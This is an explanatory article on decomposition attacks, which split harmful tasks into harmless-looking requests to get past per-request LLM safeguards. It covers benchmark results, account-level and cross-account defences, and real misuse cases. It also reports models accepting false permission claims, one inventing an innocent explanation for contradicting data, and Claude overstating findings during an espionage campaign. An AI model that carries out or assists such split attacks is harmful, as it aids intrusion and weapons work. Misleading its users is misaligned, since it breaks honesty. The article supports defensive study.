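# Splitting harmful tasks into harmless-looking requests, and defences that look beyond the single request

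## What does it mean to split a harmful task into harmless requests?

Companies that offer large language models to the public, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), forbid some uses, including help with building weapons or breaking into computer systems. They enforce these rules with safeguards, most of which judge one request or one answer at a time. Someone can sometimes get forbidden help without defeating any of these safeguards by dividing the task into parts that are each acceptable, asking for the parts separately, and combining the answers. Researchers call this a decomposition attack.

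Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) described this technique for language models in *LLM Censorship*, calling it "Mosaic Prompts". They credited Isaac Asimov with an earlier, very similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, in which several robots each do something that looks innocent to them and together poison a human.

Two practical questions depend on how well splitting works. The first is about AI safety proofs. Some proposals would have a gatekeeper release an output only with a checkable proof that it meets a written safety specification. If outputs that are each fine can cause harm together, which harms would such a proof miss? The second is about defences that use a conversation or a longer history, since a check on one request cannot catch a pattern across many. Which defences do this, how well do they work, and how much privacy do users lose?

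### The usual safeguards and what each has to go on

Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests. The model decides based on the current message, earlier messages in the conversation, and any instructions from the business that runs the application. It usually cannot verify who is asking or why. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic addresses this by having the model imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best answer for all of them, so that each answer works more like a policy than a single choice. Some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help. Others are fine to help with even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small. Anthropic suggests that thinking in policies can also help when a user splits a harmful task into "more innocuous-seeming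 chunks". That seems right when few honest people would ask for a particular chunk, but if honest people ask for it every day, the same reasoning leads the model to answer.

Classifiers are separate models that label text as acceptable or not. Anthropic's earlier system paired an input classifier, which reads the prompt, with an output-only classifier, which reads the answer without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested replacing both with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in batches as the model writes it, together with the conversation so far. The context matters because some answers look harmless without the question. Testers who tried to break both systems found about 0.019 serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries in the old one and 0.009 in the new one, which took about 50% more compute to run.

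The most general safeguard is a gate on each output. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues wrote it as a function. Let P be the set of permissible texts. Then

f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise,

where x′ is some permissible substitute, such as a polite refusal. An output classifier is one way to build the gate; a list of banned phrases is another, and a proof checker would do as well. However the gate decides, f has a single argument. Nothing in the formula refers to the texts that the gate released yesterday, or to the texts that it released to somebody else.

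A per-request, or stateless, safeguard bases its decision only on the current request or output. A stateful defence also uses earlier requests. Trained refusals and exchange classifiers fall between the two because they use the current conversation but not earlier ones.

### Divide, ask separately, combine

Suppose a university runs an AI tutor that may explain any mathematics in the course but may not solve the take-home exam. The exam problem is to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 (the first few are 3, 7, 11 and 19). A student pastes in the problem and the tutor declines. She then asks, in three separate requests, for proofs of three lemmas, the small auxiliary theorems from which mathematicians build larger ones:

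- A: every whole number above 1 is a product of one or more primes.
- B: if several numbers each leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, so does their product.
- C: two consecutive whole numbers have no prime factor in common.

She does the rest on paper. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, and let M be 4 times their product. Then M − 1 is odd and leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. By A, it is a product of primes, all of them odd. By B, they cannot all leave remainder 1, so at least one leaves remainder 3. That prime is on the list, so it divides both M and M − 1, which contradicts C. There are therefore infinitely many such primes, which solves the exam problem. The tutor proved three textbook facts and broke no rule in doing so.

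Other students ask the tutor for A, B and C because they are revising, or because their homework uses them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, call these matched controls, meaning harmless requests for the same help that an attack needs. Because of them, the tutor cannot simply stop proving lemma B. Requests like these, which serve honest and dishonest purposes equally well, are called dual-use requests.

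The student herself had to think of looking at M − 1 and know which lemmas would then finish the proof. Glukhov and colleagues made this requirement explicit in 2023 by describing a forbidden text w as a set of permissible expressions e₁ to eₙ and a structure S that specifies how they fit together. The attacker needs both, which limits the attack. Requesting a text one letter at a time gains the attacker nothing, even though no service refuses to print a single letter, because anyone who knows which letters to request and in what order already has the text. A split is useful only if the requests cover the hard work and the answers are easy to assemble.

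Software can do the dividing and the assembling too. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) automated all three steps with a second language model controlled by the attacker. This model splits the forbidden question into several self-contained subquestions, sends each to the guarded model through any input and output filters the provider has installed, and adds the useful part of each reply to its notes. After a fixed number of rounds, it answers the original question from the notes.

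The attacker's own model can be much weaker than the guarded one. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observe in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that a harmful task often combines difficult but innocent parts with easy but malicious ones. A strong guarded model will do the difficult parts and a weak unguarded model can do the malicious ones, so the strong model never has to produce a malicious output. In their tests, the two models together succeeded much more often than either alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) use the same arrangement in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, where the weak model assembles the final answer.

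Sun and colleagues include a task in their test collection only if it meets three conditions, which exclude cases that have little to do with splitting. First, the service refuses the task when someone asks for it outright. Second, the attacker's own model cannot do the task without the service. Third, the task divides into two or more requests, none sufficient alone, each of which a stateless check should allow when it comes with no history. The exam example would fail the second condition if the student could prove the theorem unaided. It would fail the third if the "lemma" were the exam problem in other words, because an ordinary per-request safeguard could refuse that request.

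Whether a piece is harmless on its own is partly a matter of judgement, but researchers can test whether it passes for harmless. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (models that act through software tools as well as answering questions), contains 253 harmful tasks, each split into six subtasks on average. It tested every subtask on three guard models (models trained to label text as safe or unsafe) that had played no part in writing the tasks, without showing them the parent task or the neighbouring subtasks. A pass from a guard model shows only that current checks let the piece through, and a careful person might still object to it, so the benchmark also compared the guards' labels with human judgement on a random sample of 150.

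### How this differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives an answer its safeguards should have prevented. The exam equivalent would be a prompt that gets the tutor to write out the full solution. Decomposition has a different aim, and Glukhov and colleagues put the difference into two scoring rules. A jailbreaker scores 1 if the model's answer falls in the set of forbidden answers and 0 if it does not. The person who splits a task scores by what he has learned. If p₀ is the probability he gave to the correct answer of the forbidden question before he asked anything, and p₁ the probability he gives it afterwards, his score is

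p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures how far his belief has moved. It is multiplied by p₁ because a large proportional change doesn't always leave him with an answer he could act on. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 and going from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold increases, but only the first gives him such an answer. With natural logarithms, the scores are about 1.98 and 0.02. If no one can jailbreak a model, every jailbreaker scores 0, but the belief-based score can still be above 0 because he can learn from answers that were all permissible.

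Some jailbreaks also involve splitting and can be confused with task splitting. In gradual escalation, a user starts with innocent questions and moves in small steps towards a forbidden one, for example from general talk about primes to a hint, then a longer hint, then the written solution. In payload splitting, a user cuts up the wording of a forbidden request and has the model reassemble it. Cunningham and colleagues call attacks of this second type "reconstruction attacks". Both methods end with the model producing something it should have withheld, which an output filter could in principle catch, whereas the model never produces such an output when the student collects A, B and C.

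The number of messages or conversations therefore does not determine the type of attack. Asking for three lemmas of a proof in a single conversation is still decomposition. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) similarly counts an interaction as containing direct harm if any single message realises a harmful intent on its own, whereas a decomposition may spread its parts over many messages, software tools and outside agents. The distinction is less clear when one piece makes up much of the task. A "lemma" that contains nine tenths of the proof is hard to call harmless, and each service has to decide how much of a forbidden task one answer may contain.

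### The needed pieces as a set

We can write the exam problem as the set of pieces it needs, {A, B, C}. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, each answer the service releases adds its piece to the recipient's ledger, and a blocked answer adds nothing. The task is complete when one ledger contains the whole set. The student's ledger starts empty and grows to {A}, then {A, B}, then {A, B, C}. If three classmates each ask for one lemma, their ledgers are {A}, {B} and {C}, and none of them has solved the problem, even though the tutor gave the same three answers to the same three requests.

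If those classmates meet in the library and share their notes, they count as one party with one complete ledger. Sun and colleagues call such a party an access coalition, which is the person or group that pools a set of answers, whether or not the service can observe the pooling.

The notation simplifies in two ways. It treats each piece as either in the ledger or not, whereas the scoring rule above allows for partial knowledge. It also assumes a single complete set of pieces, but most theorems have more than one proof, so a real exam problem has several complete sets. A tutor that watches only for A, B and C together will miss a student who uses a different proof.

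### Four scopes for a defence

How much of a ledger a defence can reconstruct depends on how much traffic it takes into account.

The narrowest scope is a single request. At this scope, the tutor's safeguard checks the request about lemma B without considering any others, so it can't distinguish the exam student from the student who is revising.

A defence that examines a whole conversation, such as an exchange classifier, can detect that A, B and C came up in the same session, shortly after someone pasted in the exam problem.

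A defence at the account level tracks a user's activity across sessions. Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can follow a user under a stable identifier, keep a buffer of past questions and answers, and block the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. Companies have begun to move in this direction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement about the safeguards on its Astra model, describes layers of trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection, and reports better handling of context across conversations. For accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests, and the monitoring uses more context.

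The widest scope covers many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a system that stores each new request alongside earlier traffic with a similar meaning, from any account. In rare cases, the system passes a suspicious group of transcripts to a second monitor, which judges whether they belong to one coordinated attack.

Even at the widest scope, the service can group requests only by what it can see. Sun and colleagues use the term "linkable group" for requests that the service can tell belong together, for instance because they share an account. Such a group may not match the people who share the answers. The service would take two sisters revising on one login for a single student interested in both B and C, and the three classmates in the library for three strangers.

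## How much does splitting a task help a misuser in controlled tests?

The value of defences that look beyond a single request depends on how much attackers gain by splitting a task. In tests where a model answers questions, the gain is large when the guarded model would refuse the whole task and the attacker's own model cannot do it. If either condition fails, the gain is small or zero. The pattern is less clear in tests with AI agents, because splitting a long task can also make it easier.

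### The first measurements

The first measurements date from 2024. Jones and colleagues tested their pairs of models partly on Python scripts generated by Claude 3 Opus, with GPT-4 as the judge. Glukhov, Han and colleagues ran their automated procedure on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems.

The models in both studies are now old, and Brown and colleagues also found that strong models would do these tasks without any splitting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues had published, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions. A misuser doesn't need to split a task that a model will do when asked, so the early studies showed that splitting can work, but not how much more it helps than asking directly.

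### Measuring what the attacker gains

Brown and colleagues built their test, first released in June 2025 and revised in April 2026, around a subtraction. Let T be a set of harmful tasks. Let r_attack(T) be the share of them that an attacker completes correctly with some method of using the strong guarded model, and r_weak(T) the share that his own weak unguarded model completes when he asks it directly. Then

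Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

is the misuse uplift, or what the strong model adds to what the attacker already had.

As in Sun and colleagues' collection, the tasks have to be ones that the strong model refuses and the weak model cannot do. Some model must also be able to do them, because otherwise a low score says nothing about safeguards. Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones and passed the results through three filters:

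- Answerable: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, which would answer such questions, all had to choose the same option. This left 4,042 of 4,800 candidates.
- Refused: Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which have strong safety training, had to decline the question. This left 1,227.
- Hard: two weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, had to get it wrong in at least four runs out of five. This left 50 biology questions.

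The exact number of candidates is unclear. An appendix describes three rounds of generation totalling 7,500 candidates, of which 57 remained before the researchers dropped the seven most similar. The same procedure produced 15 questions on cybersecurity.

The first filter also supplies the answer key. The option on which three models agreed is counted as correct, and no biologist marked the questions. The models' agreement is reasonable evidence, but models that learned from much the same text can share a mistake, and then an attacker who is counted as successful has a wrong answer. It is mildly reassuring that, across ten models that seldom refuse, scores on the new questions closely followed general ability in biology as estimated from other benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's own biology questions.

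### Results on the biology questions

The attacker in the main experiment had a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, and could call the guarded model twelve times per question. Brown and colleagues compared direct questions, four jailbreak methods and two versions of splitting. The second version used more subquestions, and its weak model had first practised splitting on harmless exam questions. The table gives the percentage of the 50 questions answered correctly.

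| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Splitting, first version | Splitting, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

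Splitting clearly beat every jailbreak on GPT-5 and o3. On the two Claude models, it roughly tied with the best jailbreak. The researchers count Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a win for splitting, but a jailbreak scored 0.7 points higher in their results, a difference well within the margin of error. Jailbreaks did better on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which refused less to begin with.

GPT-5's jump from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates what the attacker gained. The questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. GPT-5 could score far below that when asked directly because refusals count as wrong answers, and even the best jailbreak of GPT-5 scored below guessing. An attacker can always guess or ask his own model instead. In a control run, Qwen2.5-7B split the questions, answered the pieces and assembled the results by itself, and it scored between 27.6% and 33.2% depending on the number of pieces.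 Compared with a baseline of roughly 30%, GPT-5's help added about 20 points.

The same correction changes the ranking of the models. With the second version of splitting, GPT-4o was worth about 44 points to the attacker and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 52, while o3-mini was worth nearly 50 with no attack. Splitting made refusals much less effective, but by this measure the models that refused most were still the least useful to a misuser.

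The test has only fifty questions, so each is worth two points, and a different set of fifty could easily move a score near 50% by seven points in either direction. Splitting's lead over jailbreaks on GPT-5 is far larger than that. The difference between the two versions of splitting on the same model (45.3% and 50.6%) is smaller, so it is weak evidence that one version works better than the other.

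The multiple-choice format also made the test easier than real misuse. The weak model could see four options, one of them correct, while it planned the subquestions. A real misuser would have to produce an answer without options, which is harder than recognising one. Even with a correct answer, causing harm usually takes materials, practical skill and a series of other correct answers. The gain was smaller on the 15 cybersecurity questions than on the biology ones, partly because the models refused fewer of the cybersecurity questions at the start.

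### Why the gain comes from avoided refusals

The last row of the table suggests that splitting helps by avoiding refusals. o3-mini seldom refused, and splitting raised its score only from 77.7% to 82.0%, or to 81.2% with the supposedly better version. If splitting made models more capable, it should have helped o3-mini more.

Brown and colleagues looked at this more directly by counting which questions received answers. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions and 48.3% of the subquestions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures were 3% and 42.0%. Across models, the attack succeeded more often where the model answered more of the pieces. (More than half of the pieces put to these two models got no answer, so a good many of them can't have looked innocent.)

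A reverse version of the experiment used WMDP questions that the strong model would answer whole. On these, splitting gave lower accuracy than asking directly. On the questions the model refused, accuracy rose with the number of subquestions. More subquestions add computation, which often improves a model's answers, but if that had caused the rise, accuracy should also have improved on the questions the model would answer whole.

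Splitting should hurt performance when the strong model is willing to answer the whole question. A strong model that sees the whole question can use everything in it and do the reasoning itself. After a split, it sees only fragments, and the weak model has to draw the conclusion from the strong model's answers. Information can be lost both when the weak model passes on the fragments and when it gets the answers back. An attacker therefore has no reason to split a task unless the strong model would refuse it whole.

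### What happens when the attacker's own model is better

Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and an attacker can download much larger ones. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four larger models as the attacker's model, using six subquestions per question and no practice. Qwen3-235B got 73% right alone, 73% when GPT-5 answered its subquestions, and 85% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Qwen2.5-72B gained 10 points with GPT-5's help and 20 with Gemini's.

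Llama 3.1 405B is an apparent exception to the pattern, rising from 34% alone to 71% with GPT-5, but a misuser could have gained some of those 37 points without GPT-5. Part of Llama's low score alone came from refusals, which a misuser can remove from a downloadable model with a modest amount of further training.

An uplift figure therefore applies only to a particular pair of models at a particular time. Uplift shrinks when downloadable models improve and grows again when a company releases a much stronger model behind safeguards. All the guarded models in this test date from 2024 or 2025 and have since had successors, so its percentages are a poor guide to what a misuser could get today, though the mechanism should stay relevant for longer.

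*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* reports a similar comparison for agents. The tasks were ten difficult exercises from Cybench, a collection of security contests in which the player has to find a hidden string in a practice system. gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model from OpenAI, solved none of them alone. It then supervised up to ten agents running the stronger gpt-5.2. The supervisor knew the whole task, gave each agent a narrow part of it, and collected the results in a database. It solved 36.7% of the exercises when it described the parts as ordinary engineering work and 40.0% when it did not. The 3.3-point gap is less than one exercise out of ten, so the disguise lowered the success rate little or not at all. With up to twenty agents, the rate fell to 20.0%.

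GLM-5, another downloadable model, solved 90% of the exercises both alone and when it directed disguised subtasks. When it directed subtasks without disguising them, it solved all ten. Someone else's guarded model can add little to a supervisor this capable, just as GPT-5 could add little to Qwen3-235B.

These are practice systems, and the researchers treated the exercises as off limits only for the test. They say they are not arguing that models should refuse them. When gpt-5.2 received a related set of twelve exercises whole, it attempted them and solved 44.4%. The experiment shows that a model too weak for a long technical job can still direct stronger ones through it, but not that splitting got anyone past a refusal.

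The twelve exercises also suggest that splitting does not always reduce accuracy. In these tests, gpt-oss-120b worked with gpt-5.2 in a single conversation. When gpt-oss-120b handed over the whole exercise, the pair solved 41.7%. When it divided the exercise according to a fixed plan, they solved 27.8%, which fits the earlier finding that splitting lowers accuracy when the model does not refuse. But when it chose each step after seeing the result of the last, they solved 63.9%, well above gpt-5.2 alone. Each rate comes from only 36 runs, but checking each result before choosing the next step could plausibly help with any long task, harmful or not.

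### Agents with access to a company's systems

*Hidden in Plain Sight* introduces DecompBench, a benchmark that comes closer to testing whether harm gets done. Its agents work in a simulated company with a code repository, a database, file storage and a chat service, and a task counts as completed only if the agent makes every change the harmful goal requires.

The researchers designed the tasks to divide naturally. They catalogued 335 operations that are neutral in themselves, such as querying a database or posting a message. They then wrote 101 plans by hand, each a graph of steps with arrows showing which steps need the results of others. Software filled in the steps with operations from the catalogue, a model filtered out implausible plans, and GPT-4o turned the rest into instructions that state only the final goal. The researchers checked every result. Nearly half of the tasks concern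 tampering with audit records or financial crime.

Each agent received every task twice, first as a whole instruction and then as three to nine subtasks written by GPT-4o. The researchers cleared the agent's conversation after each subtask, so only the changes it had already made in the simulated company carried over. The table shows the percentage of tasks refused and completed. When a task was split, refusing any one subtask counted as refusing the task.

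| Agent | Whole task: refused | Whole task: completed | Split task: refused | Split task: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 0 | 5.7 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 0 | 6.2 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 0 | 9.1 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 0 | 16.6 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 0 | 14.6 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 15.7 | 1.8 | 32.0 |

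Three of these models came out in 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. Splitting still worked on all of them, and each completed between 43% and 53% of tasks that it had almost always refused or failed when given them whole. That is less than the older and smaller GPT-5-mini managed. Better safety training may explain part of the gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 refused split tasks more often. But even if those two had completed every task they refused, they would have reached only 64.8% and 57.3%, still short of GPT-5-mini. The rest of the gap comes from mistakes in carrying out the work. After reading the agents' runs, the researchers attributed these mistakes to overthinking. They tested each of the larger models only once, so small differences between them may not mean much.

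Across all seven agents, refusals account for 3% to 32% of failures on split tasks. The rest are ordinary errors, such as badly formed commands or misread files. These errors currently protect the victim, but developers work hard to remove errors of this kind.

Qwen3-Coder-30B is the exception. It refused fewer than a quarter of the whole tasks, yet splitting doubled its success rate from 15.7% to 32.0%. If it had completed the tasks it refused at the same rate as the rest, its success rate would have risen only to about 21%. So most of its gain probably came from shorter, simpler steps rather than from avoided refusals. The same may be true to some degree of the other six. The benchmark can't be used to check this, because it includes no strong agent without safeguards that could show how many of the tasks are feasible in one piece.

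The study does include a weak model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It refused no tasks but completed none, and made only 5.9% of the individual changes they required. An attacker with a model like that would need help, but the model that split the tasks was GPT-4o, a commercial model with its own safeguards. The completion rates therefore measure attack success, not uplift as defined by Brown and colleagues' formula.

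This test measured success more reliably than most such tests do. Fixed rules settled about three quarters of the checks, such as whether a certain row had been added to the database. GPT-4o helped judge the rest, and on a sample of 150 it agreed with one of the researchers 91% of the time. The simulation leaves out most of what a real company has, including auditors, banks, and colleagues who wonder why a record changed overnight.

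### Do stronger models give a misuser better pieces?

The comparisons so far mostly change the attacker's model or the form of the request. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) held both fixed and changed the model that answers the pieces. They had a theoretical reason to expect stronger models to be more useful.

Imagine an ideal model that answers every permitted question just as the data behind its training would. Let R* be the probability that k of its answers, once combined, give a forbidden result, and let R(n) be the same probability for a real model of size n. Let Δₙ be the real model's excess loss, a standard measure of how far its predictions fall short of the ideal (it is unrelated to the uplift Δ above). If the subquestions all come from the same distribution, then

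|R(n) − R*| ≤ √(kΔₙ / 2).

As models improve, Δₙ falls and the real risk has to approach R*. If the information needed to do something harmful is scattered through the training data, a good enough model will supply it to anyone who asks the right permitted questions. The theorem gives no cause for alarm if the data lack that information, and it does not imply that every larger model is riskier than the one before.

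The bound is also very loose. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so with five subquestions the bound is uninformative once Δₙ reaches 0.4. The loss is summed over a complete answer, so a shortfall of just 0.01 per token (a word or part of a word) adds up to 1 over a hundred tokens. The theorem is an argument about the general trend and shouldn't be used to predict an actual model's risk.

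Liao and colleagues trained small networks on text that contained the separate facts behind 100 how-to instructions but not the instructions themselves. The wider networks assigned the missing instructions a higher probability than the narrower ones did.

The test of existing models used 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 areas. A 14-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed turned each goal into five neutral questions. Eight different models supplied answers, which the 14-billion-parameter model then assembled into texts. Four other models compared pairs of texts for the same goal and chose the more useful one, and a comparison counted if at least three agreed. Within both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, texts built from larger models' answers tended to win.

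The answering models answered about 90% of the subquestions directly. DeepSeek-Chat refused outright most often, at 11.1%, and did rather poorly in the comparisons, probably because the refusals left gaps. GPT-5.2 refused outright only 1.8% of the time. It declined part of the request but still gave relevant facts in a further 19.2% of cases, and the texts assembled from its answers were still among the stronger ones. A model can apparently detect a problem with a question and still provide enough information to be useful.

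The judges are the weak point. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, at least three of the four agreed on 80.8% of the goals, but all four agreed on only 20.5%. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.066, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate exercise, four judges scored each text from 0 to 1. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 0.85 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.98. Such a small gap is hard to believe for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The score rewards text for being convincing and specific but doesn't measure whether it is correct, so small models can score well with text that is confident but wrong. No human expert assessed the texts. Liao and colleagues also did not put the 600 goals to the models directly, so their results rank models against one another but don't show how much the splitting added.

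## Has task splitting been seen in real misuse?

Companies have documented real attackers splitting harmful tasks several times since 2025. It is harder to tell how much the splitting mattered, because in many of these cases the attackers also lied to the model about who they were or whose systems they were working on. The lie often explains why the model helped better than the splitting does.

### An espionage campaign in 2025

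Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. It believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and says the attackers took private data. It did not name the victims or quantify the damage.

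The attackers built a framework that divided each intrusion into technical jobs, such as scanning a network, checking whether a password worked or extracting data. Separate instances of Claude did these jobs, and the framework combined results from many sessions. According to Anthropic, each job looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In a shorter announcement of the case, it said humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

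Splitting was only part of the method. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part. Scanning a network may be routine maintenance, but the jobs also included writing code to exploit a weakness and creating a hidden account on somebody else's system, which are acceptable only with the owner's permission. Professional testers do these things with permission, so the false story made the suspicious requests look dual-use. Without it, a per-request safeguard would have had a fair chance of catching several of them.

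It is also unclear whether Claude or something outside it split the tasks. In most of the laboratory tests, a separate model split the task, so the guarded model never saw the whole. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* also describes this case as having an orchestrator outside Claude. But Anthropic writes at one point that the framework used Claude to break attacks into jobs for other instances. If so, at least one instance saw much of the plan, and only the false story, not the splitting, could have hidden the purpose from it.

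Accounts of how the campaign was detected differ too. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic says only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, and that its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. The investigators must have connected sessions to do this, but that doesn't mean a stateful defence first detected the attack. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second, and that much traffic can stand out even if nobody knows what the requests are for.

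Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. These ordinary errors gave the victims some protection, as similar errors did in the simulated company in *Hidden in Plain Sight*.

### Logs from attackers' own machines

Anthropic worked from its own records, while Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the network company Cisco, studied logs of hackers' prompts. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave these logs on the user's computer, and hackers had accidentally exposed some of them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco Talos published its study, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, in August 2026.

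Most of the attackers in these logs got what they wanted without any sophisticated trick. One of the most common methods was to claim to own the target. Other attackers called their work a security contest or a bug bounty (a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws). Talos also found that splitting risky work across sessions and files was effective, but it did not count how often attackers used each method. The headline of Mascellino (2026), *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, gives splitting more prominence than it has in the study.

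The clearest example of splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran break-ins from start to finish without human action. Its operators worded the instructions neutrally and defined more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 numbered playbooks, each for one stage of the work, so that no agent had the full objective. Talos found evidence of successful intrusions, mostly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that the models objected.

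Talos attributes this to safeguards that judge each request on its own. That is plausible, but it is unclear from the logs how much was due to splitting and how much to the neutral wording, and nobody tried the same operation as a single request for comparison. The purpose is also less certain than in the espionage case. Security professionals use similar toolkits with their clients' permission, and Talos acknowledges that such logs make it hard to tell whether someone is working for a client.

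In another case in the logs, a false claim alone was enough to make the model reverse its judgement. A man planned to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses, and the model at first called his plan "phishing-adjacent". He replied that the addresses belonged to former users of his own website. The model accepted this without evidence and made up an innocent explanation for the parts of the data that contradicted him.

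Another attacker asked for a tool to flood a computer with traffic, supposedly to test his home network. Later messages made it obvious that he was controlling other people's devices, apparently nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model then began to object, but it had already built the basic tool. The safeguard had access to the whole conversation, but the revealing messages came too late to prevent this.

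Splitting removes context, so the model sees a piece of the task without its purpose, while a false claim adds untrue context. One fraudster in the Talos logs wrote into the model's permanent memory that all his targets were "pre-approved", so every later session began with that lie. A defence that reads more history could reconnect the pieces of a split task, but it would also read the lie, and it would still need a way to check whether the permission was real.

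### Divided work in Anthropic's 2026 report

The real case closest to the laboratory results appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An attacker in Iran used free Claude accounts, set up as 16 separate one-person organisations, to build fake login pages and other tools for spying on people inside the country. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. The safeguards "performed less consistently" when the attacker divided the projects into ordinary web-development requests and spread the work over later, smaller sessions.

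Splitting seems to explain part of the failure here, because Claude had refused the same person's direct requests. It is impossible to say how large a part, because Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided requests, and "less consistently" could describe a fall from 90% to 80% or to 10%. In another part of the campaign, Claude helped build software that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. Anthropic does not attribute this to splitting, and it looks more like an ordinary failure to recognise a harmful request. The attacker used Claude to build and test the tools, not to run live operations. Anthropic does not say how many victims there were or how it first noticed the accounts.

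The most serious case involves a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles. Its members used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write and test guidance software. They gave several instances different roles and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed their full intent. They also hid what the software was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

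Anthropic found the group through its internal investigations into suspected weapons development. By then the group had test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the members asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. Banning the accounts did not undo the help they had already received, because they had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, without Claude.

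Splitting and concealment worked together in this case, and it's hard to see how either would have worked alone. Software that steers a flying vehicle has civilian uses, so a request for part of it can pass as ordinary engineering if the sender doesn't mention the warhead. Anthropic says the people behind all four of its weapons-development cases split their work across sessions, but it describes how they did so only for the Yemeni group, so the other three cases are weaker evidence.

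### Cases that only resemble splitting

People also divide work among AI agents for reasons unrelated to safeguards. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese-speaking espionage group had a lead agent assign reconnaissance jobs to many subagents working in parallel. Anthropic does not suggest that the group did this to hide anything. Programmers organise their agents the same way for harmless projects, so a log full of narrow subtasks is poor evidence of evasion.

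An attacker can also spread misuse over many accounts without splitting it into harmless-looking requests. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake political news, and every batch contained complete fabricated stories. A better per-request safeguard could have stopped this. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* cites 2025 threat reports from OpenAI and Google, alongside Anthropic's, as evidence of distributed misuse, which may not involve splitting.

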